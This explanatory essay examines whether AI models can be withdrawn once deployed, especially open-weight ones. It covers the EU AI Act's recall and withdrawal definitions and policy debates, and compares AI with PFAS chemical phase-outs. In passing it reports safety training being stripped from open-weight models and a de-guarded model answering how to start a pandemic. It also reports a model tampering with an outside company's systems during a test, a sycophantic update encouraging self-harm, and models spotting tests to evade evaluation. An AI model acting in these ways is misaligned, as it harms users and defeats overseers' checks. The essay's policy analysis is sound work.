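# What chemical and product recall history says about withdrawing AI models already deployed

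## What it means to withdraw an AI model

Withdrawing an AI model means taking it out of supply or out of use after people have started using it. Governments have held this kind of power over physical products for decades. A regulator can ban a pesticide that farmers already have in their sheds, or require a carmaker to repair cars it sold years ago. Some regulators now hold a comparable power over AI, notably under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and others want one. How much this power can achieve depends on where the model's files are and who has them.

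A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, which a computer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the mathematical parameters with which a model turns inputs into outputs. Weights matter for withdrawal because they fit in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model without further help from the company that trained it.

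Developers differ in whether they release that file. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and users reach the model over the internet through a chatbot or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model). With an open-weight model, the public can download the weights, run them and modify them. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly, because most developers withhold the training data and code. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can access to models whose weights, data and code are free for any use. Outsiders first get the file at the fifth level, so the boundary between the fourth and fifth levels is the one that matters for withdrawal.

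### One model by two routes

GLM-5.3, a large language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, became available by both routes within two weeks. Z.ai introduced it on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because, according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model had become better at finding security holes in software than the company had planned. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that vetted security partners tried it first in controlled settings and that wider access followed. On 28 August the weights appeared on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish model files.

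For those two weeks the public could use GLM-5.3 only as a hosted model. Subscriptions started at $18 a month, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Each request went to a server, which ran the model and sent back only the answer.

At this stage Z.ai could switch the model off on its own. A host can close a single customer's account, retire a model for everybody, or replace it with another model. The consultancy DataNorth's *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3* (2026) mentions that Z.ai automatically routes subscribers' requests for two older models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.1, to GLM-5.3. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that act while a model is running, lists similar controls documented by other hosts, including Anthropic's power to throttle, suspend or end an organization's access, and OpenAI's practice of announcing a retirement in advance so that customers have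 time to move.

A cloud company that runs someone else's model can itself cut off access to it, but sometimes it also gives customers the model file. Microsoft offers Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, on its Foundry service, and lets customers export the weights to their own machines. Microsoft can stop customers from using the model on Foundry, but not from running a copy they have exported.

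The release of 28 August changed who could stop GLM-5.3. Z.ai can still take down its Hugging Face page, and Hugging Face can do so whether or not Z.ai agrees, but neither step affects anyone who already has the file. One such company, Featherless, sells access to the same weights as its own service (*GLM-5.3*, 2026). Its customers still use GLM-5.3 as a hosted model, but Featherless controls whether that service continues. People who run the weights on their own hardware are the only ones who can shut down their copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do with a model, such as monitoring its use, revoking access, updating its safeguards and discontinuing it, and adds that a developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. Z.ai's own staff helped to write the framework of Tse and colleagues, which states without qualification that open-weight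 models "cannot be retroactively closed".

By 6 September, Z.ai's Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* showed 410,074 downloads in the past month. Downloads don't show how many people obtained the model or how many copies still exist. Few of those people can have run the full model at home, because it has 753 billion parameters and Cornelißen, who called the hardware hurdle brutal, put the minimum requirement at 217 gigabytes. Many users of this "open" model therefore probably reach it through firms like Featherless. Such firms are points of control, meaning companies or facilities through which many users must pass. Tse and colleagues consider distribution platforms and downstream deployers the main remaining means of control once the weights are out.

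Other people can modify the file after Z.ai releases it. *GLM-5.3-GGUF*, posted on Hugging Face by the individual account Coder40-95, offers a compressed version of GLM-5.3 with commands for running it on one's own machine. This is a derivative, a model made from another model. Compression, or quantization, shrinks the file by storing each weight less precisely, which usually lowers quality somewhat. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, often to suit it to a particular job and sometimes to remove its refusals. Merging combines the weights of several models. Nine days after the weights came out, the model's Hugging Face page listed 37 compressed versions and 3 fine-tuned ones, and it can list only those posted on the site. Hugging Face or the person who posted a derivative can remove it, but Z.ai cannot switch it off.

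GLM-5.3 is a derivative too. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from further training. If a regulator found a serious fault in GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 might well share it, and an order naming only GLM-5.2 would leave GLM-5.3 in circulation.

A developer can make a derivative of a model without its weights file through distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's outputs. Any customer of a hosted model can collect its outputs, so models distilled from it can exist on other people's machines even if its own weights never left the server.

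### The legal definitions

The AI Act distinguishes withdrawing an AI system from recalling it. The final text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines withdrawal as "any measure aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain" from reaching the market. Recall is any measure aimed at "the return to the provider", "taking out of service" or "disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. Deployers are roughly the people and organizations who use AI in their work. A company that stops offering its system to new customers but takes no action on systems already supplied has therefore withdrawn the system without recalling it.

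The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the definitions of recall and withdrawal unchanged, as shown on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* page, which marks the amendments. The amending regulation, on the official law database EUR-Lex, added definitions of small and mid-sized companies and narrowed the term "safety component".

Lawmakers had changed the wording earlier, though, while the Act was still a draft. In the European Parliament's version, which the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert reproduces, recall meant only getting a system returned to its provider. That definition works for a toaster but makes little sense for a file, because a user who sends back a copy still has the original. The final text adds taking a system out of service and disabling it, which are both possible with software.

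Ethicists who wrote about AI recalls at the draft stage proposed a broader definition, in which a recall is any action meant to prevent harm by stopping people from using a faulty AI system, temporarily or permanently. This definition merges withdrawal with recall, and it covers temporary measures such as the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It also fits the way most companies deliver AI, as an online service that the provider can shut off without collecting anything from users. For downloadable weights, the EU's narrower terms are more useful because they separate stopping supply from the much harder job of disabling copies that users already have.

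Both EU definitions depend on what a measure aims to do. A measure meant to disable a system is a recall even if it reaches hardly any of the copies, so whether a recall worked has to be established separately from whether it took place.

Both definitions also concern AI systems, whereas the Act treats a model as something that developers build into systems. The same model may sit inside a chatbot, a coding tool and a program that sorts job applications. Disabling one of those systems leaves the model at work in the others. (The EU's powers over models themselves are in other articles of the Act.)

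The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses a system in "a personal non-professional activity". A hobbyist who runs Coder40-95's version of GLM-5.3 at home is therefore not a deployer, and the definition of recall, read literally, does not cover a system that only hobbyists have. Withdrawal has a similar limit, because supply "on the market" must be part of a commercial activity, although it may be free of charge. Z.ai's free release of its weights alongside a paid service seems commercial enough to qualify, but a free upload by a private person may not be.

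### Three tasks behind one word

When a company or regulator says it has "withdrawn" a model, it may mean that it has stopped new supply, reached the existing stock (the copies already made or in use), or dealt with derivatives. The EU's term "withdrawal" corresponds to stopping new supply, and its term "recall" to reaching the existing stock. Neither definition mentions derivatives.

Shutting down a hosted model on every server both stops the supply and reaches the existing stock, because users hold no copies. This assumes that nobody has stolen or leaked the weights and that the developer's cloud partners also shut the model down. Versions that customers have fine-tuned through the developer's API usually sit on the same servers, so the developer can shut those down too. The shutdown does not reach models that others have trained on the hosted model's outputs.

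With an open-weight model, these tasks are separate, and even the easiest, stopping new supply, is hard to finish. Z.ai and Hugging Face could stop offering GLM-5.3 today, but everyone who has the file could still distribute it at almost no cost. The owner of a defective car can sell it to only one other person, whereas the owner of a set of weights can supply thousands and still have it. Existing copies are therefore a source of new supply, and a regulator that leaves them alone cannot be confident that supply has stopped. Bengio and colleagues still regard removal from the big hosting sites as a significant barrier for casual users with bad intentions, though determined ones can find a copy elsewhere.

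Withdrawing copies that people already have means getting them to delete the copies or disabling the copies remotely. The developer of an open-weight model generally has no way to disable copies remotely. To get them deleted, it would need to know who has them, and download counts don't show that. Companies that run the model as a service open to the public are easier to find because they advertise.

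Before regulators can enforce a withdrawal, they have to decide which derivatives count as the withdrawn model. Few would dispute that a withdrawal of GLM-5.3 covers a compressed copy of it. It is less clear whether it covers a model that merges GLM-5.3's weights with those of two others, or a small model trained on its answers. EU practice offers a partial test. As Tse and colleagues summarize it, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the changes significantly alter its generality, its capabilities or its systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models). The regulator then has to deal with a new provider, who may be a pseudonymous account in another country. If the changes are smaller, the original developer apparently remains the provider of a model it cannot switch off. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026)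 observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across jurisdictions, which makes it harder to settle who is accountable for a harm.

AI models have been in wide use for only a few years, so most of the evidence on these tasks must come from older products. When a government bans a chemical, factories stop making it, but what they have already made stays in soil, buildings and old equipment. Chemical bans show how well governments stop new supply and what happens to an existing stock that nobody can easily collect. They also offer looser evidence on derivatives, because manufacturers sometimes replace a banned chemical with a close relative that turns out to do similar harm, known as regrettable substitution. Product recalls are the best evidence on reaching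 the existing stock, because sellers have to find units in people's homes and garages, and some agencies record how many owners respond. Grandfathering clauses, which exempt products already on the market from the rules for new ones, show what happens when lawmakers control new supply and deliberately leave the existing stock alone. In all three cases, once production stops, the stock can only shrink as units wear out or substances break down, but the number of copies of an AI model may keep growing if anyone can copy its weights.

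## Three views on whether deployed models can be withdrawn

Hardly anyone who writes about open-weight models believes a developer can completely withdraw one. Even companies that defend open release accept that published weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They say so in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter on Microsoft's website that more than 270 companies and organizations had signed by 3 August. People disagree about what follows from this. Some conclude that control has to come before release, because so little is possible afterwards. Others think governments can remove most use of a dangerous model without finding every copy. Still others would place legal duties on the people who decide how to release, distribute and use the model, rather than target the model itself.

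The argument intensified in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best US models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed the letter that month. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic, which also sells closed models, did not sign, and critics accused it of shielding its business from competition. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. Several signatories also have a commercial interest, since they sell the chips and cloud capacity that open-weight models run on.

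### Control before release

Bengio and colleagues argue for early control because, once weights are public, there is no way to carry out "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Casper and colleagues illustrate the point with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a repaired version, but users would not have had to install it.

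The copies that stay in circulation can also become more dangerous, because people can strip out their safeguards. Toh and Jain, in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Filters that run alongside a model are even easier to remove, since whoever runs the model can switch them off. Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Toh and Jain conclude that a regulator can learn little about a model's derivatives by evaluating the original. A regulator trying to withdraw a faulty model would have to find many versions, some of them worse than the one it had examined.

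Tse and colleagues want developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. The developer of a hosted model can stop some misuse by monitoring use and closing accounts. A developer who publishes weights has to plan for the most dangerous model a well-funded team could make from them. The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers may release green models in full, should release yellow ones in stages or to approved users, and should hold back red ones. If a model turns out to be red after its release, the framework offers no way to withdraw it, and Tse and colleagues rely on distributors and deployers as the remaining points of control.

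Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, that open-weight models come with "no undo button". They found no common standard for deciding when to publish weights, so one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous. Licence terms don't make up for the lack of a standard. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness, in which a developer publishes the weights of an advanced model only when there is credible evidence that it can control the risks. Toh and Jain propose that regulators or independent bodies assign the tiers. Small models for teaching would be open to everyone, research models would be open or gated depending on their capability, and the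 most capable models would be closed to public download.

None of these writers wants all models to be closed. Bengio and colleagues list benefits of open weights, including adaptation to minority languages, independent testing, and keeping sensitive data on one's own machine. They accept that these benefits may outweigh the risk for models too weak to be dangerous. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic's Amodei asked for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and repeated that the company was not seeking to ban open weights as a category.

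The approach depends on tests, which have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so evaluators may miss a dangerous capability. One alternative is to filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the capability never forms. Tse and colleagues consider this among the most durable defences available, because nobody can reactivate what a model never learned. The results so far are mixed. In the studies that Casper and colleagues review, filtering greatly reduced some models' knowledge of biological threats, but one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. Some faulty models will still be released, and a rule about release comes too late for them and for every model already published.

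### Withdrawal that misses some copies

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks a government can do a good deal about a dangerous model after its weights are out. He wrote *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) in response to a voluntary safety review by the Trump administration that apparently left out open-weight models. Some officials had earlier suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation from American models, and the industry had campaigned against these restrictions. MacCarthy agrees that a general ban on open-weight models would be a terrible idea, but he objects to exempting them from the rules that apply to other models.

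MacCarthy's example is Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1. During a cybersecurity test, a configuration error by the testing company let the model reach the internet, where it altered an outside company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt the newer model from the same tests because the public will be able to download it. He adds that a review is effective only if the government bans models that fail it, so he has to explain how anyone could ban a downloadable file. The weights of a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 may well be public before an American reviewer starts work, so a ban would often mean withdrawing a model that has already been released.

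Many people doubt that such a ban could work. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether anyone could implement one. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who expects a US ban to stop only legitimate American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad download the weights. MacCarthy compares this to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He replies that governments ban guns anyway, and also outlaw copyright infringement and child pornography, knowing that some people will break the law. Anyone who wants a banned model would have to find the weights on a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all four companies are subject to American law. The model would go underground, and ordinary companies would have little interest in using it.

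MacCarthy's gun comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because nobody can copy a gun for free. Model weights are more like pirated films, which are still easy to find. He also overstates how much people need the big companies. Someone who has already downloaded the weights and has enough hardware can run the model without a platform or a cloud provider. As with GLM-5.3, though, most people lack the hardware for the largest models.

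A better argument for his position comes from Tse and colleagues, although they favour control before release. They distinguish ordinary users, who run whatever they find, from skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. Ordinary users cannot remove a large model's safeguards themselves, but a professional team can do it once and upload the result for everybody. If hosting sites take such versions down, the team keeps its copy, but most of its audience loses access.

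A takedown misses people with their own copies, hardware and skill, and for some dangers they matter most. MacCarthy himself reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, after someone had removed its guardrails, how to make poliovirus in a lab and start a pandemic, and the model answered. A ban that deterred every ordinary company from using that model would have little effect on a well-equipped group that wanted the answer.

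MacCarthy takes the difficulty of foreign hosts most seriously. American law cannot easily reach a server in another country, so he looks to cooperation with China, where many of the strongest open-weight models come from. The two governments already work together against child pornography networks and online scam centres, and he suggests that the United States gain leverage by making access to its market conditional on safety rules. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks that government controls can work after publication, but only at the right points of control. It is uncertain whether China would help. In a speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as a decision in favour of open weights. But he also called for security and "controllability", and Webster (2026),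 in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, judges that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

### Duties for whoever controls the use

Buytaert (2026) argues in *Responsibility follows control* that the debate treats the decision to release a model as the only one that counts. Buytaert, who founded the open-source website builder Drupal, firmly supports open weights. He starts from the fact that a model only produces outputs. A coding assistant may write a command that would delete a database, but the command runs only if the people who set up the assistant, the network and the database have allowed it. In his view, those people should answer for the harm because they could have prevented it.

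One company typically makes many of these choices for a hosted model. With open weights, several parties make them, and Buytaert would divide the legal duties in the same way. Developers would be responsible for testing and for the decision to release. Sites such as Hugging Face would have to show where a model came from and check that its files are intact. Companies that build products on the model would be responsible for what the product can access and record, and for which actions need a person's approval. Users would be responsible for deliberate misuse.

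Buytaert once wanted something like the Food and Drug Administration for software, but now prefers to compare AI with cars. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, while a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to approve in advance. With cars, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

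Buytaert does not say what should happen when a model already in use proves faulty. By this logic, a regulator would presumably leave the model file alone, go to the companies whose products rely on it, and make them restrict those products or switch to another model. Drupal offers a loose precedent. When somebody reports a security hole, the project's security team prepares a fix in private, publishes a notice and tells site owners to upgrade, but leaves the upgrading to them. Much like a car recall, this approach depends on how many owners act.

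The signatories of the industry letter defend open weights on other grounds. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength that they can study and adapt. They add that outsiders can find and repair flaws in an open model, while a few closed models would be single points of failure. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei doubts that openness will favour defenders everywhere. He worries that in biology a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants tests before release to settle such questions.

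The US government took a position close to Buytaert's. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. NTIA's *Recommendations* (2024) advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when a model crossed one. The agency expected that the most effective action would often be downstream of the model. For instance, if AI made it easier to build dangerous objects, the government might restrict the physical materials.

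The NTIA did not rule out the other approaches. One option it listed was to order hosting platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites, much as MacCarthy now proposes. It also advised that restrictions work best before any open-weight model has a given capability, because afterwards nobody may be able to remove that capability completely. The agency called the lag between a capability's arrival in closed models and in open ones the "policymaking runway". By early 2026 Bengio and colleagues put this lag at less than a year.

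Buytaert also makes an exception for the worst cases. A government could block a release if it had clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger instead of shifting access to another country. In July 2026 Buytaert had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model was this dangerous, but thought one eventually would be. Buytaert therefore agrees with Özcan and colleagues that such models should be controlled before release, but disagrees about the burden of proof. They would keep an advanced model closed until there is credible evidence that its risks are manageable, while Buytaert would leave it open unless the government has clear evidence of catastrophic danger. The signatories' standard is harder to reconcile with their own admission that release is irreversible, because it calls for demonstrated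 rather than predicted harm, which generally comes after people have the weights.

### AI as a substance

Several writers have compared AI with materials that industry spread widely before anyone understood the harm. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026), a Substack essay, compares AI with PFAS, a family of industrial chemicals that turned up in water supplies and human blood decades after their manufacturer had seen warning signs in rats. The essayist thinks AI may be following the same course. Some of its harms are obvious at once, but others may build up slowly. For example, a program that always ranks certain job applicants slightly lower eventually does as much damage as one that rejects them outright, and it is much harder to catch.

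The essayist also observes that every analogy for AI is an argument about who should be in charge of it. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons mostly want arms control and a small circle of cleared experts. People who compare it to electricity want investment and few obstacles. By the same reasoning, someone who compares AI to PFAS is asking for something like environmental health regulation. Most of the essay is about how regulators learned to measure uncertain risks. In 1983, after American agencies had drawn very different risk estimates from the same studies, a National Academy of Sciences report urged them to separate the question of how dangerous a substance is from the question of how much danger to accept. The essayist wants AI regulators to do the same. The essayist mentions cleanup only briefly, suggesting that Superfund, the US programme for contaminated sites, might be instructive.

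The essayist concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The number of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite, whereas AI models keep multiplying and a small change can alter how safe one is. A ban on a named model may therefore miss its derivatives. AI systems also produce and summarize information, so restricting them raises questions of free expression that restricting industrial chemicals doesn't. The NTIA likewise warned that any restriction on model weights would need constitutional analysis. The essay leaves out another difference. PFAS persist whether or not anyone wants them, while model weights persist because people keep them, and a model does nothing until somebody runs it.

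The essayist credits the best-known comparison, with asbestos, to Jonathan Zittrain, a professor at Harvard Law School. Zittrain made it as early as 18 June 2019, at a precision medicine conference in Boston. *What if healthcare AI is the next asbestos?* (Mathias, 2019) gives the date and refers to a report the next day in the health news outlet STAT. *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019), posted by the Harvard research centre that Zittrain helped to found, quotes him. He said that AI is all over the place although nobody explicitly installed it, and that people might come to regret its hidden effects "after it's already too hard to get it all out".

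Zittrain made this comparison about health care three years before ChatGPT was released. Zittrain returned to it in the *Harvard Gazette* in November 2020, pointing out how easily image-recognition software goes wrong (Berkman Klein Center, 2020). MIT students had changed a few pixels in a picture of a cat, and Google's software identified it with complete certainty as guacamole. By 2023 Zittrain was applying the comparison to large language models. In an interview with The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions* (2023), Zittrain called AI extremely useful and said that companies were building it into many things where people couldn't tell it was there. When chatting with an airline's agent online, Zittrain could not tell what mixture of person and machine was answering. Zittrain said that if a serious problem emerged, it would be "awfully hard to retrofit".

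Zittrain's worry applies to hosted models as much as to open-weight ones, because it concerns products whose owners don't know what is inside them. A company can shut down its hosted model in an afternoon, but airlines, hospitals and their customers may discover only then how much depended on it. Zittrain didn't treat the comparison as a reason to oppose open release. In the same interview, Zittrain said that giving everybody a powerful and harmful technology might be a bad idea, but that leaving it to a few companies might be bad too, and expressed bemusement at people who find the choice obvious.

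Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* (2026) raises a similar concern about dependence. Inventors introduced celluloid in the 1860s as a substitute for ivory in billiard balls. Within about a century, plastic was in packaging, hospitals, cars and toys, and scientists were finding debris in remote parts of the ocean. American lawmakers have since restricted some uses, such as microbeads and, in some places, shopping bags, but the 2024 national strategy on plastic pollution is not binding. The essay argues that once daily life depends on a material, it is very hard to remove one use without disrupting others. AI has not yet reached that stage, so governments still have time to decide where they want it, and the essay recommends the EU's risk-based rules as a guide.

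All of these comparisons support acting early. They are weaker evidence that later action fails, because they use materials already notorious for being hard to remove. Estimating how often withdrawal works would also require looking at ordinary recalls and successful bans.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about questions of fact, and older products offer some evidence on them. One question is whether the existing stock lasts. Özcan and colleagues correctly write that people can copy and redistribute published weights indefinitely, but the files do no harm unless someone runs them, and people tend to leave old models for better ones. Özcan and colleagues found that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. If users switch that quickly, a dangerous model might fall out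 of ordinary use without anyone ordering its withdrawal. Someone who wants it for a particular crime has less reason to switch, as long as the old model still works for that purpose.

Withdrawal also depends on how many of the deployed copies anyone can reach. Bengio and colleagues stress the copies that no authority will ever find. MacCarthy stresses the users who depend on a few large companies, but gives no figure for their share. Casper and colleagues warn that the spread and use of open-weight models are hard to track. Buytaert's scheme faces the same problem, since a duty on product builders does little if regulators can't find them or the builders ignore the notice. Recall records at least show how much a notice achieves when the maker has to rely on other people.

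Even if they knew that number, people would disagree about how valuable a partial withdrawal is. Suppose a withdrawal ends nine tenths of a model's use. If the fault is bad medical advice or unfair ranking of job applicants, harm rises roughly with the number of users, so most of it goes away. If the fault is that the model helps people make a pandemic virus, one remaining user may be enough to cause the harm, and someone who wants to make a virus is unlikely to be among those who stop using the model. Advocates of control before release usually have the second kind of fault in mind. MacCarthy's argument is strongest for the first kind, although the poliovirus example belongs to the second. A partial withdrawal may also give defenders time to prepare.

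The last disagreement is about old products under new rules. A law that governs only future releases leaves every published model in circulation, and users who dislike the restrictions on new models can keep using the old ones. How much that matters depends on how quickly the old ones become obsolete. But old models can also weaken the new rules. Buytaert would compare a new model with the tools people can already get, and Bengio and colleagues describe a similar test of "marginal risk", the risk a release adds to what already exists. Under such a test, each dangerous model left in circulation makes the next one look more acceptable. Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of small increases can add up to a large one, even when regulators had good reason to accept each release.

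## What remains of a chemical after it is banned

How long a banned chemical remains depends on how fast the existing stock disappears and how much new material still arrives. A short formula separates these two factors.

### The half-life formula

A half-life is the time in which half of a given amount disappears. If S₀ is the stock on the day of the ban, h the half-life and t the time since the ban, the remaining stock is

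S(t) = S₀ × 2^(−t/h) + A(t)

where A(t) is what is left of everything added after the ban. If nobody adds anything, A(t) is zero and the stock halves every h years.

Manufacturers put PFOS (perfluorooctane sulfonate), a member of the PFAS family, in stain repellents and firefighting foam. People take it in with food and water, and their bodies get rid of it very slowly. *Half-life of serum elimination of perfluorooctanesulfonate, perfluorohexanesulfonate, and perfluorooctanoate* (2007) measured it in blood collected over five years from 26 retired fluorochemical workers who were no longer exposed at work. In all 26, the level fell as the half-life formula predicts. The average half-life of PFOS was 4.8 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0 to 5.8.

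Suppose a worker retires with 100 units of PFOS in the blood. With a half-life of 4.8 years, about 24 units remain after ten years and about 6 after twenty, and it takes 32 years to get down to 1. Small errors in the half-life matter over such periods, since 3 units would be left after twenty years at the low end of the confidence interval and 9 at the high end.

Someone who keeps taking in a fixed amount of a chemical every year never gets down to zero. The level in the body settles where yearly loss equals yearly intake, at h/ln 2 times the yearly intake, where h is the half-life in years. For a half-life of 4.8 years, that is nearly seven years' worth of intake.

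Continuing exposure can make a chemical seem to leave the body more slowly than it does. *High serum PFAS levels in a population after exposure through drinking water* (Lyu, Harada and colleagues, 2026) reports on 17 women in western Tokyo, where the metropolitan government had stopped using contaminated wells for tap water in June 2019. Between 2020 and 2023 the women's average PFOS level fell from 13.9 to 8.1 nanograms per millilitre of blood serum, which gives a half-life of 3.9 years. But people across Japan carry about 2.5 nanograms per millilitre from other sources, and the women were presumably still absorbing PFOS from those sources too. When Lyu and colleagues subtracted this background, the estimated half-life fell to 2.7 years. *Estimation of per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) half-lives in human studies* (Rosato, Batzella and Canova) lists ongoing exposure among the likely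 reasons why published half-lives differ so much.

### PFOS and PFOA in American blood

In May 2000, under pressure from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 3M, the main manufacturer of PFOS, announced that it would stop making the chemical by the end of 2002. By then, PFOS had been building up for decades. *The unintentional role of chemical regulation in regrettable substitution* (Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) recounts that 3M confirmed in 1975 that PFOS matched a substance other scientists had found in human blood, but did not notify the EPA until 1998. Between 2006 and 2015, eight companies also phased out PFOA, a related chemical best known for its use in making Teflon. Both phase-outs were voluntary, so they are direct evidence about ending production but only indirect evidence about legal bans.

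Blood tests for PFAS, part of the US national health survey since 1999, show a large effect on people. According to EPA's *Biomonitoring* (2025), the median PFOS level in women aged 16 to 49 fell from 24 nanograms per millilitre in 1999–2000 to 2.3 in 2017–2020. The level that only one woman in twenty exceeded fell proportionally less, from 50 to 8. For the population as a whole, ATSDR, the federal agency for toxic substances, reports declines of more than 85% for PFOS and more than 70% for PFOA. Nearly everybody still has some PFAS in their blood.

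With a half-life of 4.8 years and no new intake, 24 nanograms would have fallen to about 1.7 over those eighteen and a half years. The measured 2.3 is somewhat higher, which fits with people still taking in a little. The comparison is rough because the survey tests different women each time, and the youngest in the last round were born around the time 3M stopped production.

It is also unclear how much of the fall was due to the phase-out. *Adapting existing toxicokinetic models to relate perfluoroalkyl and polyfluoroalkyl intake to biomarkers* builds a model that reproduces the survey results and uses it to estimate Americans' PFOS intake. The estimate peaks in 1990 at 14.9 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day, drops to 2.5 by 1998 and reaches 0.24 in 2017. If these estimates are right, more than four fifths of the decline in intake came before 3M's announcement. The early figures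 are less reliable than the later ones because the survey has no PFAS measurements from before 1999. ATSDR credits the manufacturers' phase-out with part of the fall in blood levels, which seems fair.

Other PFAS have declined less. *Urine-to-Blood Partitioning of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances in Human Biomonitoring* reports that average levels in the same survey fell by 52% for PFHxS and 16% for PFNA.

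A survey also detects only the chemicals that researchers test for. In *Presence of Legacy and Emerging PFAS in Human Liver Specimens*, Agudelo Areiza, Becanova and colleagues (2026) measured 54 kinds of PFAS in 211 American livers that tissue banks had collected between 2000 and 2024. The total fell by 94% over the period, or by 68% after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and liver health. In eight livers from the early 2000s, they also measured all the organic fluorine they could extract, including fluorine from compounds they couldn't identify. The PFAS on their list accounted for less than a tenth of it. This result is preliminary because the sample is small and comes only from the early 2000s, but it suggests that large amounts of unidentified chemicals can be present even when the known ones fall steeply.

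### What stays in water and soil

PFOS leaves the body intact. Much of it goes down the drain, and treatment plants concentrate some of it in sewage sludge, which farmers have long spread on fields as fertilizer. Maine banned that practice in 2022, and Michigan restricts it based on the sludge's PFAS content, according to McGuireWoods' *Contaminants Compass* (2026). PFOS hardly breaks down in soil and groundwater, so it lasts far longer there than its 4.8-year half-life in blood would suggest. Agudelo Areiza and colleagues cite a count of more than 9,300 contaminated sites in the United States.

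Ronneby, a municipality in southern Sweden, had one of the worst cases of PFOS contamination on record. Firefighting foam from a military airport had been seeping into the groundwater, probably since the mid-1980s. When the municipality noticed in 2013, the drinking water from one of its two waterworks contained 8,000 nanograms of PFOS per litre, according to *Associations between perfluoroalkyl substances and serum lipids in a Swedish adult population*. The current American limit is 4 nanograms per litre. Ronneby closed the waterworks that December and supplied everyone from the other one. *PFAS Environmental Pollution and Antioxidant Responses* reports that residents' PFOS levels then fell with a median half-life of 3.5 years. Cutting off the contaminated water protected people without the municipality having to clean the ground first, which would have taken far longer.

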